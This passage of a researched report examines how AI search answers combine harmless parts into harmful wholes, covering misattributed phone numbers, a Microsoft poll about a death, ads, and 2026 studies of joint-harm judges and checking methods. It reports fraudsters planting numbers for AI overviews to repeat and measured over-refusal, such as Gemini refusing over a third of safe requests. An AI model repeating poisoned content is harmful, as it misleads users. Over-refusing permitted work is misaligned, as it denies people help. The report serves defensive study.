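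The researchers also reported their findings to Google and OpenAI. Google told them that misleading AI output was out of scope for its programme that pays for reports of security flaws. OpenAI closed the report as not reproducible because its models' replies vary between queries. That seems a poor reason to close it, since a fraudster needs the false number to appear only some of the time. The replies do vary, so a test that finds no false number today is weak evidence about tomorrow's answer.

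Repetition across websites is weak evidence when one person controls all the posts. According to the FBI, an Oregon man named Daejon Love posed as an injured San Francisco 49ers player on several social networks while he and an accomplice took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women. Some of the women became suspicious and searched for him. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) describes an AI Overview that called Love a wide receiver for the team, and he allegedly shared screenshots of it as proof. The posts were false before Google's system summarised them, so this was planted material too.

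A Google AI Overview gave the personal phone number of Rogelio Delgado, an artist at Skybound Games, as that of Funcom's main corporate office. In October 2024, a father called Delgado to complain about *Conan Exiles*, a game developed by Funcom, and later sent him a screenshot of the overview. Delgado had left Funcom more than eight years before the call. Windows Central's *I am aghast* reports two explanations. Delgado guessed that Google's system had taken the number from his résumé, which lists Funcom as a past employer. Other people traced it to a mistaken company listing on LeadIQ, a service for finding sales contacts.

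If Delgado was right, this was joint harm: the number and the employment history were each correct, and the system joined them because they were close together on a page. If the number came from LeadIQ, the false pairing already existed and the overview repeated it. The second explanation is better supported, so the best-known possible case of a mismatched number may well have come from an ordinary bad source. Another unsettled case involves a software developer in Israel who received customer service calls after Google's Gemini gave out his number, according to Gizmodo (2026).

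In June 2025, Google gave people searching for the non-emergency police line in Salem, Oregon, the private number of AI researcher Melanie Mitchell's husband. He received voicemails about matters such as erratic driving on the highway, which the police presumably never heard. Mitchell told AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results* that she concluded Google's AI had made the number up, because it appeared nowhere else on the internet. Google replied that its overviews were about as accurate as its other established search features.

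These causes need different checks. If Mitchell is right, a rule that every phone number in an answer must appear on a cited page would have stopped the Salem number. The rule would have allowed Delgado's number under either explanation, and it would allow every planted number, because planting a number means putting it on a page. Requiring the company's name to appear near the number adds almost no protection, since résumés and fake listings both meet that requirement.

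Comparing the number with the company's own contact page, or with a vetted directory, would catch errors from all three causes. Mike Blumenthal and Lily Ray, two search specialists consulted by The Washington Post, say that Google already has vetted information on businesses and should take phone numbers only from there. Ray would also prefer that Google not show overviews for these searches.

The newspaper's investigation suggests another check, which is to compare answers to different questions. Its reporter and Blumenthal found that Google and ChatGPT also gave Rivlin's number for other cruise lines, including Disney and Princess. Competing companies rarely share a helpline, so the repetition was a strong warning sign. A whole-answer check applied to one answer at a time would have missed it, because each answer contained only one company and one number.

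### Links that vouch for their neighbours

Readers are usually told to look at the link beside a phone number before calling. This is sensible, but a PDF on a hacked university website has the university's web address, so someone who glances at the link without opening it will feel safer for no good reason.

Links can mislead readers even when nobody has hacked anything. Chirag Shah, a professor at the University of Washington, told AARP that source links can be worse than no links because they give readers "a false sense of validity". The same article cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which people who saw an AI summary were about half as likely to click on a search result as those who didn't. A link chosen for its topic can therefore make a sentence or number seem credible when the linked page doesn't support it, and relatively few readers will find out.

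### Products that other people bought

Online shops often suggest products that customers bought together in the past. One simple measure of the association between products $a$ and $b$ is called *lift*:

$$\text{lift}(a, b) = \frac{P(a \text{ and } b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

where each probability is a share of past orders. If 1% of orders contain $a$, 2% contain $b$ and 0.1% contain both, the lift is $0.001 / (0.01 \times 0.02) = 5$, so customers buy them together five times as often as chance would predict. Real recommendation systems are more elaborate, but they learn from the same sort of behaviour.

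Lift does not measure whether products are safe together. Suppose many parents who buy a baby's car seat also buy a padded insert from another company. The seat is good on its own, but its maker may have crash-tested it without an insert, and padding under the straps can leave them too loose. The high lift shows only that many parents bought both. If the shop then displays the two side by side, more parents will buy both, which raises the score further. Parents are also likely to read the suggestion as advice that the products fit together.

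### A poll about a death

In October 2023 Microsoft's news service republished a Guardian report about Lilie James, a 21-year-old woman found dead at a school in Sydney. Microsoft's software generated a poll and placed it beside the report. Readers could vote on whether they thought she had died by murder, accident or suicide, according to Search Engine Land's *The Guardian accuses Microsoft of damaging its reputation with offensive AI-generated poll*.

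Whether the poll was acceptable on its own depends on whether a checker knew that the woman was real, which the wording alone might not reveal. The same question would be harmless beside a chapter of a detective novel. Next to the news report, it turned her death into a guessing game. The report itself was ordinary journalism, but the component that wrote the poll had a different purpose. The Conversation describes the poll as designed to keep people engaged with the story, which would make them more likely to respond to advertisements.

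The placement caused a second harm, because readers assumed that the Guardian and its reporter had written the poll, and some called for the reporter to be dismissed. People naturally attribute a box beside an article to the article's publisher, even if nothing on the page says so. A better-written poll could have caused the same confusion, though with less anger. Anna Bateson, the Guardian's chief executive, asked Microsoft to add a note taking full responsibility, and to tell users whenever it used generative AI to create extra features around other publishers' journalism. Such a label would have protected the reporter, but the poll would still have hurt the dead woman's family.

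Microsoft removed the poll, opened an investigation and switched off its automated polls on all news articles, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches probe after AI poll on woman's death sparks blowback* (2023). Bateson also pointed out in the letter that the Guardian had previously asked Microsoft not to apply experimental AI to its journalism. Switching off the whole component is blunt, but it is the only correction among these incidents that clearly prevents the same combination from recurring. A news story loses little without a poll, whereas Google could hardly switch off pictures or phone numbers.

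### Adverts and the limits of topic rules

Adverts are harder for a company to give up. Google's and OpenAI's 2026 rules instead keep them away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. These rules can prevent many inappropriate pairings without anyone checking each advert against each answer. However, they depend on the system recognising the subject, and on permitted subjects the auction still decides which adverts appear.

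Suppose someone asks how to keep slugs off lettuces in a garden where a dog plays. The answer recommends copper tape and warns that some slug pellets can kill dogs. In a simplified auction, an advert's score is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the chance of a click. A pellet maker bids $1.00 for an advert with a 4% chance of a click, which scores 4 cents. A seller of copper tape bids 60 cents for one with a 5% chance, which scores 3 cents. The pellet advert wins because the auction doesn't account for the risk to the dog.

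Gardening is an ordinary commercial topic, the pellets are a legal product, and the advice is correct. Google requires an advert inside an overview to match the overview's content, but this might not help, because the warning itself contains the words "slug pellets". A label such as "Sponsored" would show who paid for the advert, but a hurried reader could still mistake the product for part of the recommendation.

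Distress is harder to recognise than a subject like politics. A person who asks which belongings sell fastest before the rent is due may be desperate, but a topic filter could easily class the conversation as shopping. An advert for an expensive loan would then be a good commercial match, and could appear unless a separate rule excluded it. OpenAI's brand safety check might flag an unhappy conversation, but it is designed to protect brands, and a polite question about selling a sofa may pose no risk to them.

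Google's exclusions also cover only adverts inside an overview, so an advert could appear directly under an overview about a medical condition without breaking the rule. The two positions may look much the same on a phone.

Xu and colleagues' audit can't show whether Google's rule works, because it found no adverts inside overviews on any subject. A test would need a comparison group of overviews on permitted subjects, some of which contain adverts. If 5% of those overviews contained an advert and the rule had no effect, the chance of finding none in the audit's 74 health overviews would be $0.95^{74}$, or about 2%, so finding none would be fairly good evidence that the rule was working. If only 1% contained one, the chance would be about 48%, and the sample would have to be several times larger. A test of OpenAI's rule would also need conversations in which people are distressed but never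 mention health.

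## How well models judge parts read together

Comparing a phone number with a directory, or a photograph with its original caption, catches one known kind of mismatch. A more general approach is to show the assembled parts to a model that can read both text and pictures, called a *joint judge*, and ask whether they are safe together. Several research groups tested joint judges in 2026. Most used material that a person might send or post, so the results measure a skill that a joint judge would need, but not how well one would work inside a search engine.

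### A picture and a question

*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Apple, is one of the most thorough tests. It contains 8,187 pairs, each with a real picture and a written query. The researchers had a language model propose simple search terms, such as "market". For harmless pictures, the model also had to think of a harmful question someone could ask about the picture. The researchers discarded the question and kept the search term, which gave them harmless pictures that could still become part of a harmful pair. A model then wrote a new query for each picture found.

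People rated the picture, the query and the pair separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline material mentions a harmful subject without promoting it, as when someone asks about the history behind a violent photograph. Three trained annotators usually rated each query and each pair, but only one researcher rated the pictures, so agreement between raters can't be measured for the pictures.

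The picture, the query and the pair were each rated safe, borderline or unsafe, which allows $3^3 = 27$ patterns, of which 17 occurred. Two rules account for the ten missing patterns. A pair with an unsafe query was always rated unsafe, and a pair with a borderline or unsafe picture was never rated safe. A pair with an unsafe picture could still be rated borderline if the query was safe.

The safe-safe-unsafe pattern occurred. In one example, a user shares a picture of a rooftop and wonders what falling feels like. Neither the picture nor the remark is alarming alone, but together they suggest that the user is thinking of suicide.

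Palaskar and colleagues asked five models to sort the pairs into the three levels. Accuracy was around 90% when the picture, the query and the pair were all unsafe, but only 20% to 55% when the picture and the query were each safe and the pair was unsafe. Random guessing would get 33%. A model that called an unsafe pair borderline got no more credit than one that called it safe.

The lower figures also come from very few cases. The paper's count of comparisons between annotators implies that only about 40 of the 8,187 pairs were safe-safe-unsafe, so each model's accuracy on them is uncertain by roughly 12 to 15 percentage points. That is too imprecise to rank the models, but the gap from 90% is much too large to be due to chance. Annotators agreed 82.5% of the time on these pairs, slightly more often than on pairs where everything was unsafe, so the cases weren't unusually ambiguous.

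To find out where the errors came from, Palaskar and colleagues also had the models rate each picture and each query alone. In 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had rated both parts correctly. In the rest, it had rated at least one part wrongly, so a model that judges pairs also needs to be good at judging each part alone.

The models also made the opposite mistake. When a picture was unsafe, they tended to call the pair unsafe even if the query was a harmless question about history. A model that mostly reacts to each part separately would likely make both mistakes, missing harm when every part is innocent and wrongly seeing it when one part is alarming. The models also relied more on the words than on the pictures, since their verdicts on pairs agreed more closely with their verdicts on the queries alone than with those on the pictures alone.

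### What an F1 of 74.6 means

The paper's main comparison covers seventeen models and uses a score called *F1*. It combines recall with *precision*, the share of flagged cases that really are harmful:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A judge with 90% recall and 10% precision has an F1 of only 18%, although the ordinary average of the two is 50%.

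For this comparison, the researchers counted borderline pairs as safe. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 tied for the best score among models, 74.6%, while human annotators reached 91.0%. The human score is slightly inflated because the researchers compared each annotator with a majority vote that included that annotator's own vote.

A judge doesn't need any skill to score well above zero. Unsafe pairs make up 32.8% of the collection, so a judge that flagged every pair would have 100% recall and 32.8% precision:

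$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.328 \times 1}{0.328 + 1} \approx 49.4\%.$$

GPT-4o scored 54.1%, which is barely better. GPT-5's F1 and its accuracy of 81.6% together imply that it caught about 82% of the unsafe pairs and flagged only about 19% of the others.

The same arithmetic explains why GLM-4.1V, an open model, scored 99.8% on MSTS, an earlier collection of 400 pairs, but 51.9% on Apple's collection. Every pair in MSTS is harmful, so a judge that always answers "unsafe" gets a perfect score. Apple's collection also contains thousands of harmless and borderline pairs, and GLM-4.1V evidently flagged most of them as unsafe.

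### Asking for more care

Palaskar and colleagues tried to improve judges by telling them to consider the picture and query together. The prompt had five steps: describe the picture, summarise the query and its intent, analyse how the two work together, apply the safety policy and give a verdict. On the three-level task, this raised GPT-4o's F1 from 45.8% to 54.4% and a small Qwen model's from 42.3% to 51.4%. Three stronger models changed by a point or less, and two of those got slightly worse. The prompt apparently helps weaker judges use knowledge they already have but adds little for stronger ones.

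The researchers also tested how two models respond to the pairs, as opposed to how they rate them. Each model worked once under an instruction that stressed avoiding harm and once under an instruction that stressed being helpful. The table gives the share of requests that each model refused:

| Model | Instruction stresses | Safe pairs | Borderline pairs | Unsafe pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | Avoiding harm | 34.7% | 62.4% | 90.8% |
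| Gemini 1.5 | Being helpful | 4.6% | 10.4% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Avoiding harm | 12.9% | 23.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Being helpful | 22.7% | 30.7% | 57.5% |

Gemini either refused more than a third of the safe requests or went along with almost half of the unsafe ones. Ideally, it would have refused only the unsafe requests. With the helpful instruction, Qwen refused more safe requests and fewer unsafe ones. So a developer can't count on the wording of an instruction to make a model more or less strict, let alone better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones.

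### Harm spread over several pictures

Pictures in a composite answer can also be harmless individually but unsafe together. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (Lv, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a post with pictures of scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down, which in sequence suggest an overdose.

The researchers built 1,434 harmful sets, most of them by machine. A language model invented a harmful scene, split it into visual clues and described a harmless picture for each clue, and image generators produced the pictures. The researchers also took sets from two existing tests of how well models compare pictures and relabelled them.

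GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the results, and a set got an automatic label only if all three agreed. The models often disagreed, so the researchers also recruited four PhD-level annotators. Two annotators reviewed each set, first picture by picture and then as a whole. The team discussed disagreements and revised or removed any set that stayed unclear. They then added an equal number of harmless sets and kept 574 sets for testing, half of them harmful.

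Four of the judges in the test were commercial moderation services, which accept one picture at a time. For these, Lv and colleagues pasted all the pictures in a set into a single image. They tested the other models both ways:

| Judge | Recall, pasted | False alarm rate, pasted | Recall, separate pictures | False alarm rate, separate pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | 10.5% | 4.9% | – | – |
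| OpenAI moderation | 16.4% | 3.5% | – | – |
| Baidu | 22.0% | 3.5% | – | – |
| Tencent | 30.0% | 16.7% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.5% | 10.1% | 75.6% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.4% | 9.8% | 86.1% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.1% | 9.1% | 94.1% | 32.8% |
| MiShield-8B | 70.0% | 3.1% | 92.0% | 9.8% |

The services missed most of the harm, which is unsurprising because they were designed for single pictures. The gap between them and the other models is still large when the other models also judge pasted images, which is the fair comparison. Safety training evidently doesn't teach a model to connect pictures, since Llama Guard 4, a safety model that Meta trained for both text and pictures, caught only 5.6% of the harmful sets even when it received the pictures separately.

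Pasting the parts into one image lowered recall by about 15 to 30 points for each of the four higher-scoring models. A screenshot of a composite answer also puts several parts in one image, so a judge that reads the screenshot may miss connections between them, even though it sees the layout. A judge that receives the parts separately may miss harm that comes from the layout.

With separate pictures, Claude caught nearly all the harmful sets but also flagged about a third of the harmless ones, while GPT-5.4 flagged fewer harmless sets but missed more harmful ones. The scores for Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini may be slightly too high because these three models helped to label the sets.

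The researchers made their own judge, MiShield-8B, by training a small Qwen model on about 2,300 examples. Each example contained a three-sentence explanation of which objects mattered, how they related across the pictures and what followed, and then the verdict. Training raised the share of harmful sets the model caught from 45.0% to 92.0%, but also raised its false alarm rate from 3.8% to 9.8%.

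It is less certain how much of this would carry over to other material. The training and test sets came from the same process, so MiShield may have learned patterns specific to that process along with the general skill. When the researchers left whole categories of harm out of training, its accuracy lead over GPT-5.4 shrank from 6.4 points to 2.

Some of the labels are also debatable. MiShield flagged a set with a meat stall and anatomical models of organs, but the annotators considered the set safe. It passed another with raw meat on a butcher's counter and men in lab coats handling mannequins, but the annotators considered that one unsafe because it suggested human butchery. Another pair of annotators could easily have labelled these two sets the other way round.

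### Associations that lead anywhere

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Covert Toxicity in Multimodal Data via Toxicity Association Graphs*, tried to help judges notice hidden connections. Their collection has 2,122 pairs of a picture and a text that are harmful only together. An example would be a picture of white powder and a contact code, which together hint at a drug sale. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 74% of the pairs as harmful, Claude Sonnet 4 42% and GPT-4o 27%.

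The researchers then gave each model a map of associations for the picture and the text. The map starts with the items in both, adds as many as six related ideas for each, and repeats this over several layers, so flour can lead to cocaine. With the map, Gemini recognised 80% of the pairs, Claude 72% and GPT-4o 38%. Gemma 3, a small open model, rose from 26% to 79%.

All of those pairs were harmful, so the scores don't measure false alarms. When Wu and colleagues mixed harmless material into three collections, the map raised Gemma's accuracy on their own collection from 42% to 55%, but lowered it from 65% to 54% on the hateful memes dataset and from 74% to 49% on a third collection. The researchers accept this because they consider a missed harm worse than a false alarm. Still, a map with hundreds of associations will connect many harmless things to something bad, and a judge that follows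 them all would flag ordinary material such as recipes.

### High scores without combining anything

A joint judge can also do well on a badly designed test by looking at only one part. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in five public tests of whether models consider a picture and a request together. In their example of what such a test should measure, asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the picture shows fresh food and unsafe if it shows spoiled food.

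All five tests had a shortcut. In one, MSSBench, each of the 578 pictures appears with several requests, but the correct verdict for a picture never changes, so a judge could ignore the requests. Zhang and colleagues report that another audit, *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), also found flaws in MSSBench's labels. In two of the other tests, simple colour statistics separated the safe pictures from the unsafe ones almost perfectly, so a program could pass them without recognising any objects.

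To make the picture alone useless for spotting harmful requests, the researchers paired each of 198 pictures with a harmless request and a harmful one. They trained simple classifiers on the internal states of two small models, then measured how well the classifiers ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier for the larger model scored 0.94 with the real pictures and 0.96 with a blank grey image instead. The wording was enough to identify the harmful requests, even in pairs that contained none of 80 words associated with danger.

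Their better solution crosses two pictures with two requests. For the dish, the four cases would be:

| Picture | "What does this look like?" | "How should I serve this?" |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh food | Harmless | Harmless |
| Spoiled food | Harmless | Harmful |

A judge that sees only the picture or only the request can find the harmful case at most half the time, because even if it picks out the spoiled food, for example, it has to guess between the two requests. In 600 groups like this, classifiers that used both parts ranked the harmful case first 95.8% of the time for one model and 93.0% for the other. Both models therefore hold the necessary information about both parts.

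However, a classifier that received separate summaries of the picture and the request, which the model had never processed together, still got 93.0% and 85.9%. Because it was linear, the classifier added a score for the picture to a score for the request. Adding works in this test because only one case in four is harmful. Spoiled food and a question about serving each get a high score, so the harmful case, which combines the two, has the highest total.

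The same trick fails for mushrooms. Take photographs of the field mushroom and the destroying angel, and passages that call the first edible and the second deadly. Both mismatched pairs are dangerous, since someone who has learned the wrong picture of a deadly mushroom may not recognise the real one. Let $a$ be the score for a photograph and $b$ the score for a passage, with $F$ for the field mushroom and $D$ for the destroying angel. Then

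$$[a(D) + b(F)] + [a(F) + b(D)] = [a(F) + b(F)] + [a(D) + b(D)].$$

The two mismatched pairs have the same total score as the two matched pairs, so the mismatched pairs can't both score higher than both matched pairs. A test for composite answers would need groups like this, where a judge has to notice whether the parts agree.

Zhang and colleagues studied classifiers inside small models, not finished judges such as GPT-5.4, so their results are better evidence about the tests than about the best models. The results still give a reason to distrust a high score on a single test. When the researchers trained a classifier on one public test and used it on another, its ranking score fell to between 0.48 and 0.67, and the low end of that range is no better than guessing.

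Commercial products also seem to rely heavily on the wording of a request. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) tested image editors, including Gemini and GPT. Gemini refused 87.1% of edits with unsafe wording but only 24.2% of neutrally worded edits to unsafe pictures, and GPT refused 81.6% and 22.4%. Those pictures were unsafe on their own, so the result doesn't measure joint harm, but a system that overlooks them because the request sounds innocent may well overlook subtler harm that arises only when picture and text are combined.

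### Judging what models produce

The tests described so far mostly concern what a person sends or posts. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) judged models' outputs, which is closer to checking a composite answer. A small Qwen model rated each output twice, once alone and once with a summary of the user's request. In their example, an instruction to open a panel and disconnect the red wire may seem harmless but is risky if the request concerns high-voltage equipment.

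One part of the test has 314 questions in which a picture and a text become harmful when combined. For a Gemini model that can read and make pictures, the judge rated 2.9% of the outputs unsafe when viewed alone and 8.0% unsafe when viewed with the request. About 29 outputs were unsafe by at least one of these standards, and a check of the outputs alone would have caught about nine of them.

Giving the judge the request also made it more reliable. On edited pictures, it agreed with human annotators 93.0% of the time with the request and 79.9% without it. For example, a picture of a person with a slight mark on the face is hard to rate without a request showing that the user asked for an injury.

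These figures depend on the judge, though. When given the request, a much larger Qwen model rated 31.2% of the outputs that Peng and colleagues used for comparison as unsafe, while the small one rated 23.3% unsafe. Every request in the test was malicious, and the summary told the judge the intent. A summary of a question about field mushrooms would give the judge no warning, because the person asking has no malicious intent.

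*UnifiedAttack* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined replies that contain both text and a picture. Across five older models, an automatic judge rated between 24% and 44% of the replies to harmful requests as harmful, even without the paper's attack. The researchers chose requests for which a picture should add to the harm, but the judge gave each reply a single score, so the results don't show how many of the replies rated harmful had harmless text and a harmless picture.

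### Hate and weapons, but no mushrooms

In most of the harmful cases in these tests, a person or model started from a harmful idea and then disguised it or turned it into a request. Accidents in composite answers involve no harmful idea at any stage, and each component's choice is reasonable. A judge that has become good at detecting hidden intentions could therefore miss the danger in the wrong mushroom answer, because there is no hidden intention to detect.

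The categories of harm differ as well. Apple's fifteen categories include hate speech, self-harm, weapons, terrorism and fraud, and the seven that Lv and colleagues use are similar. Neither list has a category for mistaken identity, poisonous food or dangerous drug interactions. A perfect score on both tests would therefore be little evidence that a judge could catch Georgiev's photograph beside the article about a killer. To catch the mushroom mismatch, a judge would have to know enough about fungi to recognise the species in the photograph and notice that the passage describes another one.

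Dangerous combinations that arise by accident may be easier to catch in one respect, because nobody has tried to hide them. A judge that also received each picture's original caption would therefore need much less skill. The closest existing tests are probably those on mismatched news photographs and on biographies that mix up two people. But those tests measure whether a combination is accurate, and many inaccurate combinations are not dangerous.

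### One harmful answer in a thousand

Like the detector for mismatched photographs, a joint judge would probably flag mostly harmless answers. In the test by Lv and colleagues, GPT-5.4 had 75.6% recall and a false alarm rate of 6.27% on separate pictures. Suppose it did as well on a million answers, of which 1 in 1,000 carried joint harm. It would flag about 756 of the 1,000 harmful answers and 62,600 of the 999,000 harmless ones.

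Only about 1 flagged answer in 84 would be harmful. Other judges would have the same difficulty:

| Judge | Harmful answers flagged | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 756 | 244 | 62,600 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 861 | 139 | 188,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 941 | 59 | 327,200 |
| MiShield-8B | 920 | 80 | 97,500 |

The share of GPT-5.4's flags that are correct depends heavily on the assumed rate of harmful answers. If 1 answer in 100 were harmful, about 1 in 9 flags would be correct. If 1 in 10,000 were harmful, only about 1 in 830 would be.

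False alarm rates could be lower in real use than in the test, because some of the test's harmless sets look suspicious. One shows collectibles, cash changing hands and handwritten records, which the annotators took for a hobbyist's sale and GPT-5.4 classified as an illegal deal. A judge would presumably flag an answer about tomorrow's weather much less often. Recall could also be lower for accidental harm than for the kinds of harm in the test. The major companies have since released stronger models, which may do better on both measures.

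To see how much better a judge would have to be, let $\pi$ be the share of answers that are harmful, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false alarm rate. At least half of the flags are right when

$$f \le \frac{\pi r}{1 - \pi}.$$

With $\pi = 0.001$ and $r = 0.756$, the limit is about 0.076%, or roughly 1 false alarm in 1,300 harmless answers. GPT-5.4's false alarm rate in the test was 83 times the limit. A test with 287 harmless sets couldn't confirm such a low rate, because a judge that made no mistakes on them might still have a true rate of about 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that a judge met the limit would take nearly 4,000 harmless answers with no false alarms.

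## Checking the whole answer before it is shown

At the error rates measured so far, a joint judge would flag dozens of harmless answers for each harmful one it caught, so a search company can't rely on a judge alone. It can prevent or catch many mismatches earlier and leave the rest to the judge. One procedure for this has five steps:

1. Choose parts that are likely to fit together, and keep their headings, captions and warnings attached.
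2. Compare each statement with its source, including whom it is about and when it holds.
3. Test pairs of parts for conflict.
4. Give a joint judge the question and the page as the user will see it.
5. Replace or drop a faulty part, or withhold the answer, and check again after every change.

Researchers have tested several of these steps separately, mostly on text and mostly for accuracy. Their results indicate roughly how well those steps work, but not how much joint harm the full procedure would prevent.

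### Choosing parts that fit together

The simplest rule is to take the picture and the text from the same page. This would have prevented Hristo Georgiev's photograph from appearing with the article about the serial killer, which had no picture of him. But it would not have helped Leigh-Anne Pinnock or Sarah Silverman, because in both cases the picture and the text came from the same article. A stronger rule also requires the picture's original caption to name the subject of the text. Fewer answers would then have pictures, but most answers don't need them.

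A passage of text loses its heading or introduction, the equivalent of a caption, when a system splits up the page. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* (2024) describes a remedy in which a language model reads the whole document and writes a short note, usually 50 to 100 tokens (very roughly 40 to 75 words), to go in front of each passage. In one example, a sentence about "the company's" revenue gets a note naming the company and the quarter. The share of relevant passages missing from the top 20 search results fell from 5.7% to 2.9% with the notes, and to 1.9% when a second model also reordered the results. The notes cost about a dollar per million tokens of text, and a system has to write them only once.

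Those figures measure whether a search finds the right passage, not whether the answer is safe. The note protects the reader only if the model writing the answer receives it. Anthropic says that passing the note to that model may improve responses.

Later work confirms that the notes help with search but shows that they can be wrong. Hou and Chen (2026), in *ConTra*, trained small models to write very short notes, rewarding notes that made the right passage easier to find. One version of the training also penalised notes that the document didn't support. In a manual check of 200 passages, 4.5% of that version's notes contained factual errors, compared with 16.0% without the penalty. Search scores were nearly the same for both versions, because a false note that repeats the words of a query can still push the right passage to the top. The training didn't reward notes for including warnings,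 so a company that cares about safety would have to add that reward.

Where a system cuts the page also matters. *Semantic Entanglement in Vector-Based Retrieval* (2026) cites a clinical test by Gomez-Cabello and colleagues in which 87% of answers were at least somewhat accurate when the cuts adapted to the text, compared with 50% when passages had a fixed length. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) checks an extract shown unchanged by asking whether the full source supports it. The full page advised against the actions listed in the seizure snippet, so the snippet should fail this test, but only if the checker's copy of the page still has its headings.

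The company can also withhold all or part of an answer. Google withholds overviews on some sensitive subjects, but evidently not on health in general. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 detailed health questions in September 2026, and 96.4% of them got an overview. They recommend that Google withhold overviews when questions become too complex or risky. This would also remove some helpful advice, because in 94.9% of the emergency cases they graded, the overview referred the person to care with appropriate urgency. A milder option is to withhold only the picture, since an answer about first aid or a criminal case usually makes sense without one.

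A better document filter can't replace these measures. Yang, Zheng and colleagues, in *ShieldRAG*, built one that is very effective against toxic documents. It ranks each document $d$ for a question $q$ by

$$S(q, d) = u(q, d) + \lambda\, s(d),$$

where $u$ measures relevance, $s$ measures safety and $\lambda$ sets how much safety counts. It also discards documents that seem too toxic. To train the safety score, the researchers had a language model rewrite clean texts as toxic ones while the scorer learned to detect them. On one set of questions, planted toxic documents reached the top of the results 95% of the time without the filter and never with it.

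But $s$ takes a single document as input, so a document's safety score doesn't depend on the rest of the answer. ShieldRAG would pass two sound treatment guidelines whose drugs interact, because neither guideline is toxic. This part-level check is still useful for harmful parts that fall outside the definition of joint harm.

### Comparing each statement with its source

Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, tested how well software can tell whether a text supports a statement. They used a public collection of 29,320 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. Their system checks each claim with two fast models, and uses a slower one unless both are confident that the text supports the claim. It accepted 81.9% of the supported claims and caught 77.2% of the unsupported ones. Its overall score of 79.5% was level with the best on the public leaderboard in November 2026,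 where about a point separated the top five published systems. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the system.

Errors in checking single claims compound over a whole answer. The overviews in Xu and colleagues' audit contained about 13 claims on average. If the system's errors were independent, an overview with 13 supported claims would pass every check only $0.819^{13} \approx 7\%$ of the time. One of the fast models alone accepted 89.1% of supported claims, which raises the figure to 22%, but it caught only 66.6% of unsupported ones. Claims in ordinary overviews may be easier to check than those in the test. Even so, a company could hardly block every answer in which one claim fails, so a failure should lead to a closer check of that sentence.

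Checking who a statement is about requires more than checking its words. Hobbs and Hinson describe an AI-drafted message that credited a real attorney with a real appeal decision that he had written about but never litigated. Chiang and Lee's method is suited to catching this kind of error because it checks each person's facts only against pages about that person.

To catch missing conditions, a checker needs a verdict between "supported" and "unsupported". *SemanticCite* (2025) labels a statement "partially supported" when the source supports its core but the statement omits an essential caveat. A statement that gives an adult dose without saying it is for adults would get this label.

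Missing warnings are harder to check because the checker has to decide what should have been there. *One note in three* (2026) studied software that writes notes of medical appointments. A panel of models confirmed 20.7% of suspected attributions to the wrong person or source, but only 6.1% of the 1,284 suspected omissions. Many of the suspicions may have been wrong, but the paper explains the pattern mainly by what a panel can verify, since the three types of error confirmed least often all required a judgement about what belonged in the note or how firmly to state it.

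A checker can also approve every statement in a text that is misleading as a whole. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes and had a model retell the same events in a different order. In their example, Mike is violent, then he and Amy break up, and Amy later goes out with John. In the reordered version, the outing comes first and seems to provoke the violence. The researchers measured how often each checker scored a true summary above a reordered one, where guessing would get 50%. FActScore, which checks facts one at a time, got 50.5%. The best existing method, a model that read the whole text, got 64.2%.

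The Zheng team's checker also compares the order of events with the source, and it scored more than eight points higher than the other methods that split up the text. Checking the order helps with stories but doesn't catch every misleading answer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of logical methods for fact-checking, treats this as a real limit, because readers infer more from a text than its statements strictly imply. Logical methods do well on arithmetic. One system in the survey checked financial claims against filed data and accepted none of 600 incorrect ones. A similar check could work for doses and cooking temperatures.

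The audit by Agnoli and colleagues gives another reason not to treat support as a measure of safety. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements in health overviews, give or take about 12 percentage points, and that 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. When a parent asked about a child's bumped head, one overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was on none of the cited pages. These results are far worse than the 11% of unsupported claims in Xu and colleagues' audit, probably in part because the questions were longer and the checking software was different.

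Yet overviews that were better supported by their sources scored no higher for medical accuracy and completeness. The model may write much of an answer from what it learned in training, with links that only loosely match it. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost, and checking statements against sources can't detect omissions.

The wording of the checker's question matters too. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) gave models 46 false answers from AI agents that had relied on misleading output from a software tool. The table gives the share of verdicts that accepted a false answer:

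| Question | With the tool's output only | With the missing facts as well |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

The sample is small, and its authors selected the false answers, so the rate is unlikely to be zero elsewhere. But the result suggests giving a checker both the passage and the page around it, and asking whether the answer is correct as well as whether the passage supports it.

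### Testing pairs for conflict

The pair test checks a picture against a name by comparing the picture's original caption with the subject of the text. Checking two passages requires a model to read both and determine whether they contradict each other.

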